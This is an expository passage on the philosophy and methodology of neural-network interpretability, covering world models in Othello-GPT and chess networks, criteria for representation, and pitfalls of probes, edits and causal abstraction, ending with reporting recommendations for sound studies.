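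A chess program can favor bringing its queen out early even if its code has no rule about when to do so. Suppose a program adds up the value of its pieces, plus a tenth of a pawn for every move those pieces could make. It is playing White, and both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares. Moving a knight to f3, the usual move, would give its pieces 27 possible moves, while moving the queen to h5 would give them 39. The program therefore prefers the queen move by 1.2 pawns.

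Dennett holds that we may attribute a belief to a system if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places this view in a tradition of interpreting minds from behaviour, which he notes has gradually lost favour to approaches that also consider internal mechanisms.

Realists about representation reply that the remark summarises behaviour without explaining it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that a system can follow a rule that is written nowhere inside it, but argued that the system must explicitly represent whatever the rule operates on. In the invented program, the rule operates on the number of available moves. If we set the weight on that number to zero, the program stops bringing its queen out early. A second program might bring its queen out early because it copies openings from a book. The remark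 would be just as true of that program, which has no such weight to change.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The remark about the queen can be behaviourally faithful for both programs, but it has no intermediate steps to compare.

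Both kinds of description apply to Othello-GPT. It plays as if it followed the general rule that a move must trap a disc, but researchers have found only many local rules, so this description is like the remark about the queen. When we say that its activations mark an opposing disc on D4, however, we are referring to a direction that researchers can edit.

### Information, use and error

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. According to Yetman's summary in *Representation in large language models* (2025), the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

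Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) measures the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) measures what remains once we know *Y*. If a disc is equally likely to be "mine" or "yours", the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that is right 99% of the time for either label reduces it to 0.08 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.92 bits about the disc. A probe that is right only 60% of the time still shows that they carry at least about 0.03 bits. Yetman's version of the condition requires only an amount above zero, so it excludes very little. It is also symmetrical, since the board carries as much information about the activations as they do about the board, but nobody would say that the board represents the network.

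The use condition excludes much more. Harding ties it to a particular task, so the same activations can count as a representation in one task and not in another. Yetman objects that this makes representations less useful for explanation, since a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. That is a good reason to look for representations that serve many tasks, but a network need not have them. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named but not the language it used to continue a passage. A description that left out the task would miss this difference.

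Yetman rejects the condition that error must be possible. Harding justifies it with an idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman points out that a driver who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is correct only about the highways.

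These examples show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but not that something can represent a property without being able to misrepresent it. The possibility of error also helps settle what a state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses a brain area that responds to faces and, let us suppose, responds in the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. If all that matters is what the activity correlates with, the area represents "a face or a socket" and never makes a mistake. To say that it mistakes a socket for a face, we have to consider what the activity is for.

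The same problem arises in Othello-GPT. Suppose that after some unusual series of moves, the direction for "yours" on D4 is active although the disc there is "mine". We could say that the direction represents an opposing disc, in which case it is wrong here, or that it represents "an opposing disc, or any disc after that series of moves", in which case it is right. If later layers then produce moves that would be legal only with an opposing disc on D4, the first description is better because it explains the illegal moves as well as the legal ones.

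Training may provide another standard. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss theories on which a state represents something only if a process of selection, such as evolution, produced it, and argue that training is such a process. On this view, the direction marks opposing discs because marking them improved predictions during training, and an unusual game can make it fail to mark them correctly. Chalmers suggests that the possibility of error is mainly a requirement for any good theory of representation, rather than a guide to what a state represents. That would explain how Yetman can leave it off the list without making error impossible.

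### Correspondence of structure

Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* distinguishes states that correlate with something from groups of states whose relations to one another match relations in the world. On a paper map, distances between dots correspond to distances between towns. Such a correspondence is exploitable if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relation and if the matching relation in the world matters for the system's task. A traveller exploits the distances on the map when measuring them with a ruler, but not when only reading the names of the towns.

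This requirement separates two cases with similar probe results. Lepori and colleagues found that language models' activations for words on a hidden grid came to resemble the grid, but the models failed to use the distances between these activations in a new task. In the taxi network, adding the activation direction for one intersection and then giving the network a turn usually activated the direction for the next intersection. The network's processing therefore follows the relation between the two directions, as Shea requires.

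Othello-GPT's activations have less of this kind of structure. They encode the state of each square, but the fact that three squares form a line seems to be stored mostly in the weights of the neurons that combine those states. The encodings of individual squares meet the conditions for information and use, but they don't form anything like a map.

### The formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition of "world model" that researchers can test. All three had worked on the original Othello-GPT study. They split a network at some layer into a function *f*₁, which turns the input into activations, and a function *f*₂, which turns those activations into the output. An observation function α produces the input from a state *w* of the world. The activations contain a world model if

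$$\varphi(w)=g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

where φ and *g* are both simple functions. The equation compares two ways of arriving at the same description, one that starts from the world and one that goes through the network. The paper's own worked example is a neuron that tracks the mood of product reviews, but the definition fits Othello-GPT well.

| Symbol | Meaning in Othello |
|---|---|
| *w* | a game in progress, including the board |
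| α | keeps the list of moves and discards the board |
| *f*₁ | the first seven layers |
| *g* | a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" |
| φ | reads the same labels from the real board |
| *f*₂ | the last layer and the output step |

Suppose Black has just made the first move of the game, which turns one of White's two discs black. It is White's turn, and the board has one "mine" square, four "yours" squares and 59 empty squares. The network receives only the token for Black's move. The probe must still label all 64 squares correctly, including "yours" for the flipped disc, which lies on a central square that has no token.

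In practice, the two sides need only agree approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour. But *g* and φ must be simple, because if *g* could be any function, we could define φ as whatever *g* produced, and every network would contain a world model.

One further condition excludes trivial cases by requiring that a world model be learned, meaning that no equally simple function can extract it from the input. In Othello, the occupied squares fail this condition because a linear probe can read them from the list of moves. Garg's comparison with a baseline that ignores flips indicates that the colours of the discs meet it.

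Llama-2's map of the world may not meet the same condition. Statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of places, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work is needed to show that the model learned its map rather than finding it in the data.

A world model is emergent if no simple function can extract it from the output. If a simple function can, the task almost forces the network to have the model. In Othello, playing on the empty square is legal both in the line "mine, yours, yours, empty" and in the line "mine, mine, yours, empty". So a list of legal moves often doesn't determine whose disc is second, which makes the board emergent.

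AlphaZero is a less clear case. The network has to output a forecast of the game's result, which is itself an evaluation of the position, so it is not very surprising that a probe can approximate Stockfish's total score. Mate threats are better evidence, because neither the forecast nor the move probabilities directly show whether a mate threat exists.

A world model is causal if it determines some aspect of the output. Let *h* extract that aspect, in this case the set of moves that the network treats as legal, and let φ₂ stand for the rules of Othello. For activations **z**, the condition is

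$$h\big(f_2(\mathbf{z})\big)=\varphi_2\big(g(\mathbf{z})\big)$$

In ordinary games, this condition could hold even if the network ignored the decoded board, because both sides would agree with the real game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing it on activations that no input produces. The edits to Othello-GPT produced such activations, and the condition held to a good approximation.

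A world model is causally complete if it determines the whole output. The board could be a complete model for a network trained on random games, whose ideal output gives every legal move equal probability. It could not be complete for a network trained on human games, because the best prediction also depends on who is playing. A world model is local if it holds only for some inputs. For example, in the network trained on both Othello and DelFlank, a decoded Othello board is correct only when the game is Othello.

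The definition covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions, so Othello-GPT can satisfy it without having any general rule for flipping discs. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of move sequences does not satisfy it, because accurate behaviour is not enough. Vafa and colleagues instead define a world model by the sequences a network allows. This is one reason a network can have a world model by one definition but not the other.

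### Weaker and stronger senses of "representation"

Baker and colleagues find three main uses of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the weakest sense, any state that carries information about something represents it, which is why machine-learning researchers can call every layer a representation of the input. In a stronger sense, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. A successful linear probe is typical evidence for this. In the strongest sense, the system must use the information, and showing that it does usually requires an intervention.

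Some apparent disagreements come from switching between these senses. Balogh and Jelasity write that decoded boards have no causal role in most of their chess models. They are denying that the last layer represents the board in the strongest sense, but their accurate probes show that it represents the board in the second sense.

The strongest sense isn't always the most useful. Controlling a robotic arm with brain signals requires signals that a computer can decode, whether or not the brain already uses them. But a functional description is a claim about what a state does for the task, so only evidence of use can fully support it. According to Baker and colleagues, decoding helps to explain how a system could possibly work, while intervention helps to explain how it actually works.

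The criteria distinguish an incorrect representation from a correct one that is misused. A person wearing glasses that shift the image sideways still receives good information about where a cup is, but reaches to the wrong side of it. A chess model may likewise represent every piece correctly and then move one that is blocked.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

"Mate" and "h4" are concepts, while "White can mate on h4" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts in a network isn't enough, because the same concepts can appear in a plan and in its prohibition. Finding the proposition isn't enough either, since a system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Chalmers calls these ways of relating to a proposition propositional attitudes, and imagines a log that records an AI system's attitudes over time. In his example, a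 chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a queen move will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move.

Chalmers reads the Othello probes as propositional because each one tests a complete claim, such as "there is a black disc on E4". Editing the network's internal state changes its moves accordingly, which adds evidence that the network treats the claim as true. In this limited sense, the state works like a belief. To avoid assuming that the system has a mind, Chalmers speaks of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have.

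The attitude is much less clear for the future rook move in Leela. The activations might represent a prediction that the rook will go to h4, an intention to move it there, or only the possibility of moving it there after the knight sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues showed that this information affects the first move, which is consistent with all three. "Leela considers a rook move" is safer than "Leela plans a rook move" because it doesn't specify which of the three is correct.

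Word lists from the J-lens have a similar limitation. The word "reward" in a list doesn't show whether the model expects a reward, wants one or is ignoring one. The sentences that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce state whole propositions, but their details are often wrong.

### Comparing the cases

The table below applies the criteria to the main cases. "Computed" means the network made the information easier to extract than it was in the input. "Coherent" means the separate states form one consistent account of the board, the map or the line of play. The last column gives the source of the terms in the description.

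| Case | Decodable | Computed | Used | Able to misrepresent | Coherent | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, mate threats | yes | yes | untested | untested | untested | human |
| AlphaZero, new concepts | no labels to test against | unclear | untested | no standard of correctness | untested | foreign |
| Othello-GPT, board | yes | yes | yes | yes, after edits | mostly | human, after a change of labels |
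| Karvonen's chess models, board | yes | yes | yes, in middle layers | yes, after edits | mostly | human |
| Leela, third move | yes | probably | yes, in selected puzzles | unclear | unclear | human |
| Leela, squares a rook defends | yes | probably | yes, in one position | yes, after an edit | untested | human |
| Taxi network, random walks | yes | yes | yes | yes, without edits | mostly, but not on long routes | human |
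| Taxi network, shortest routes | with some probes | yes | weakly | unclear | no | human |
| Claude, unstated steps | yes | yes | in most tests | yes, after edits | untested | human, single words |
| Llama-2, locations of places | yes | doubtful | untested | untested | untested | human |

Many of the differences between these cases come from the experiments rather than the networks. AlphaZero may use its representation of mate threats just as Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but nobody has published the edits to AlphaZero's activations that would show this. Decoding a representation requires only recorded activations and labels, whereas testing whether the network uses it also requires a prediction of how the output should change. This prediction is easy to make when it concerns which moves are legal, because the rules determine that. It is much harder for a concept such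 as king safety, which affects many moves slightly.

The evidence about error also varies in strength. In most cases, the researchers created the false state themselves, and the network's response shows that later layers rely on the state whether or not it is true. The taxi network provides better evidence because it sometimes activates the wrong intersection on its own. Correcting this prevented many illegal turns, so the false state helps to explain real failures.

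Coherence seems to depend strongly on the training data. A network trained on random walks or random games has to distinguish situations that a network trained on shortest routes or expert games can often treat as the same.

The terms in the vocabulary column depend mainly on the method used. A probe trained on human labels can only return human concepts, and the basic J-lens can only return single words. The change from black and white to "mine" and "yours" shows that researchers can correct their terms when a simpler description better predicts the effects of edits. The new concepts from AlphaZero are harder to assess. Schut and colleagues can measure how strongly a position shows one of these concepts, but nobody can state what the concept stands for or identify a position that the network misrepresents. If representation requires the possibility of error, we can't yet confirm that these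 vectors represent anything, even if they are useful for choosing puzzles.

### From representing the board to understanding the game

The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from the Othello-GPT study that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026) examines how far the evidence supports this.

The case for using the word "understanding" is strongest if it has a modest meaning. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of it, the model tracks the property without memorising it, there are fixed rules for relating the model's terms to the real thing, and the system can use the model to make predictions. To separate tracking from memorising, the paper compares description lengths. A hypothesis *H* captures a pattern in the data *D* only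 if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D)$$

where *L* is the length of the shortest description. Stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the data. A table of every game seen in training would save nothing and would fail on new games. Othello-GPT succeeded on a quarter of the game tree that its training data had left out.

The paper concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game and the state of the board. But its definition of understanding applies to one property at a time, and the evidence covers only where the discs are and which moves are legal. Understanding in this sense also comes in degrees. The paper argues that deep learning systems typically have a "fractured" understanding that few general principles unify. Othello-GPT's separate rules for different lines of the board fit that description well.

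Wu grants that a network represents something and uses it correctly, and asks what else follows. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same program for finding routes. The map records which of the 15 pairs of places are directly connected. Both systems can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before, so they are not looking up stored answers. Each then receives a complete report of the connections in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the report, but the other can't make maps and keeps the old one. Questions about the old map would not have revealed this difference, however many were asked.

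Applying a stated rule is also different from discovering it from examples. Wu describes devices with four features, each present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and six possible rules for which devices belong to a category. Six well-chosen labelled examples are enough to identify the correct rule. But a system could apply any of the six rules perfectly after reading a description of it and still be unable to work out from examples which one is correct.

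The probes and edits of Othello-GPT reveal part of the mechanism that produces legal moves, so they justify expecting legal moves in positions that nobody has tested. They don't justify expecting the finished network to learn the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the network's way of representing the board, but the training procedure is not part of the finished network. The network that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games does a little more, since it uses the moves so far to estimate which game is being played, but it only chooses between two sets of rules that it learned in training.

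This limits what we can infer from "understands" but doesn't show that the word is wrong. Most people who understand Othello learned the rules from someone else, and many could not have worked them out from lists of moves. Wu accepts this and doesn't require someone to have discovered a concept in order to have it. The argument also applies to Ng's inference from Othello-GPT to language models in general. A small network trained on one game shows that predicting the next token can produce a representation that the network uses, but we need separate evidence to tell whether a particular language model has one for a particular subject.

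Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act toward goals, and they find the evidence for these dispositions inconclusive. Othello-GPT illustrates this distinction, because it predicts moves for both players without favouring either side.

The Othello model also learned from random legal moves, so nothing in its training favoured winning moves over losing ones. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Othello if they could point out every legal move but did not know that the player with the most discs wins. After further training on the question, the Othello transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested could usually identify which colour had more discs, but predicting legal moves had never required it to compare the totals.

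## How a convincing reading can be wrong

A description of a network can be false even when a probe is accurate and an edit changes the output as predicted. Some errors come from the choice of data. A probe for mate threats may detect only a queen next to the king, and puzzles full of sacrifices may reveal a mechanism that the network rarely uses elsewhere. Other errors come from the methods themselves, so better data alone would not remove them.

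### When the probe does the work

A probe with enough weights and training data could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board by itself, even if the network had only copied the list of moves from layer to layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this applies to any task, as long as the activations preserve all the information in the input.

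"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is a probe that predicts which of 45 grammatical labels a word has, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

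| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real labels, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labelling, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Using fewer training examples or penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not help reliably.

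Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise each word's usual label. Comparisons between layers therefore need a control at every layer, like the one McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero.

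Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe learned the task without help from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests in the paper indicated that it learned unusually little by itself. Activations can help a probe predict random labels, for example by making it clear which word the model is processing, and the paper questions the assumption that they can't.

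A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position can't explain the whole result.

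Random labels can show that a probe is memorising, but for board games the main danger is that the probe learns the game's rules itself. A probe that had learned the rule for flipping discs would fail on random labels, because they follow no rule, and would therefore look selective. A better control is to train the same probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

### Readable features in untrained networks

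In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and they left out the usual correction for this. If 1,000 measurements have nothing to do with emotion, about 50 will still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

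*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model that has random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive. Statistical correction removes such weak correlations. Effects far above chance that also appear in an untrained network are harder to deal with.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such effects in sparse decomposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other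 texts activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. A control that replaced each word with new random numbers at every occurrence scored close to chance.

One possible explanation is that the features come from the text. Suppose that a few properties out of many, such as the presence of a particular word, describe each piece of text. If **z** lists these properties and the input encodes them as **x** = *D***z**, a random layer that multiplies the input by *W* produces

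$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$$

A network with random weights preserves the sparse properties of its input, but in different directions. An autoencoder can recover these properties and a reader can recognise them, although the network has learned nothing. Random layers may also make their input sparser, and Heap and colleagues could not determine which effect matters more.

The trained and random networks did differ in one way. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, most features responded to just one token or a few, however deep the layer. The average readability score did not show this difference.

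In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In some versions, they froze either the features' output directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

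The version with a limit of 0.8 is less random than it sounds, because a direction of length 1 that has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a learned part of length 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). But the scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features that a network uses.

These results don't show that features from trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they do. In chess, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language often coincide with rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Even so, the high ratings chess players gave Leela's features could partly reflect simple facts in the input, such as which piece stands on a square. Comparing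 those ratings with ratings of features from an untrained copy of Leela would show how much.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on many randomised networks. If the real network scores higher than all *B* of them, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.048. Randomising only some layers, or using a partly trained network, can give a stricter comparison.

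### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An intervention tests whether activations affect the output, but it can create an effect that is absent when the network runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden activations. For an input *x*, these are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The input reaches the output only through *h*₃, because *h*₁ holds the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could change the output but is always 0.

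Now suppose that we patch activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, with *h*₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, patched along the direction (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last edit replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and not at all in *h*₂, so the edit adds 2 to each. This gives *h*₂ a value it never has in normal use, and the output rises by 4. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the input.

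Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the model should predict "Mary". They searched one layer's neurons for a direction along which an edit would make the model respond as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They measured success by how much of the model's preference for the right name the edit removed, where 100% means the preference is gone and anything higher means it has reversed.

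| Part patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| all of the layer's neurons | −8% |
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| the same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |

Many directions in this layer could be misleading. The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. Some of these will correlate with the order of the names. The first row gives another reason for doubt, because replacing all the neurons' values with those from the other sentence did not weaken the model's preference. Patching the single direction probably worked by creating a combination of activations that neither sentence produces.

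In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They apply the test to *h*₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction in the small network. When they remove the part of it that cannot affect the output, the edit produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

However, this result depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the output 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5, because only one direction in this network can affect the output and both edits reduce to a patch along it. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions can affect the output.

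Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that, in GPT-2, the edit to the neurons changed the predicted name only about 4% of the time, whereas an edit to the activations passed between layers changed it about 70% of the time. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component matters if editing it removes half of a preference, even if the edit rarely changes the answer. Their argument is reasonable in general, but neither group would regard this direction in the neurons as a good account of how GPT-2 tracks the order of the names.

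Edits to the boards in Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess models are less prone to this error because their directions came from probes trained to decode the state of each square, not from a search for whatever changes the moves. The researchers also edited the activations passed between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. When a direction comes from a search, Wu and colleagues recommend finding it with many examples and testing it on others. A search based on a single pair of facts can find a direction that merely makes the model give the second fact's answer.

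### When too many algorithms fit

Editing one square tests one variable, and causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each of its variables maps onto some part of the network's activations, so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

A network might receive two pairs of symbols and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes *L* (whether the left pair matches) and *R* (whether the right pair matches), then checks whether they are equal. For the input AA BC, *L* is true and *R* is false, so the output is "no". For AB CC, *L* is false. If we copy this value of *L* into the first run, both variables are false and the output becomes "yes". A network that works this way should also switch from "no" to "yes" when researchers copy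 the activations that correspond to *L* from the AB CC run into the AA BC run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

The variable *L* doesn't have to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible map φ that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers, some of which they assign to *L*. They replace those with the corresponding numbers from the other run, then convert the list back into activations. φ is usually a linear map, such as a rotation.

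Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what can happen without that limit. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that four further conditions hold:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
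- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

The proof relies on each input leaving a unique trace. A complicated enough map can use this trace to identify the input, combine it with the copied value of *L*, and choose activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. Like an overly powerful probe, the map performs the computation itself, and the network supplies little more than a record of the input.

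Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models for the task with two names. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names recurred. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test somewhat informative again. Agreement was then nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they cannot formally justify the restriction. A practical argument for it is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded variable immediately. A map with eight layers, however, may carry out steps that the network never performs.

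The linear restriction also helps us choose between descriptions of Othello-GPT. With an unrestricted map, "black and white" fits the network as well as "mine and yours", but with linear probes and edits, "mine and yours" fits better. The restriction is still an assumption, though, since networks may encode some information nonlinearly.

Another useful restriction is that the map must work on new kinds of input. In the task with two names, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names missing from its training data. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would have missed this failure. If the model had a variable for the order of the names, the map should not have depended on which names they were.

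A third approach is to count the map's complexity against the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression. On that view, a map that needs a large network of its own explains little. It is still unclear how much extra accuracy should justify a more complicated map.

Even with these restrictions, several explanations may fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several pathways in a network can each be sufficient for the same output, so incompatible explanations can all pass a test. More varied interventions can rule out some of these explanations. If two still fit equally well, researchers should report both.

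### How much a reading explains

A description can be true and still leave out most of what determines the output. For sparse decompositions, a common measure of completeness is the explained variance. If **x** stands for the activations, **x̂** for their reconstruction and **x̄** for their average, it is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

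Korznikov and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data whose features they knew. They stored 3,200 features in 100 activations, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features. A rare feature adds little to the variance, even if it decides the output whenever it is active.

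Researchers can measure the effect on the output more directly by running the network on the reconstructed activations. Let *E* be the network's normal prediction error, *E*<sub>rec</sub> its error with the reconstruction and *E*<sub>0</sub> its error when the researchers set the activations to zero. The share of performance recovered is

$$1-\frac{E_{\text{rec}}-E}{E_0-E}$$

If the model's error is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the layer set to zero, the reconstruction recovers 95% of the performance. Even a crude reconstruction can score well on this measure, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage. The remaining increase of 0.3 might be as large as the gap in error between the model and a much smaller one, so studies should also report the errors themselves.

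When an explanation names particular components, researchers can test whether those components are enough by disabling everything else and comparing the network's output with its normal output.

Each measure depends on what researchers want the explanation to predict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the general measure as an explanation's average error over a stated set of questions about the network. For example, an explanation based on the decoded board in a chess model might have a small error on questions about which moves are legal and a large error on questions about which legal move the model rates highest. If even the best explanation of a given type has a large average error, that type is inadequate for those questions.

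### What a sound study should report

- Whether the claim is that a property is decodable, that training made it decodable or that the network uses it, and how the researchers chose the inputs.
- The same measurements on an untrained network, with a control for the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take.
- For edits, the effects of random directions and of patching the whole component, with results on inputs that played no part in finding the edit.
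- The kind of map that the researchers allowed between the description and the activations, their reason for allowing it, and any rival descriptions that fit equally well.
- How much the results vary between training runs, random starting weights and data sets.
- How much of the output the description leaves unexplained, and on which inputs it fails.
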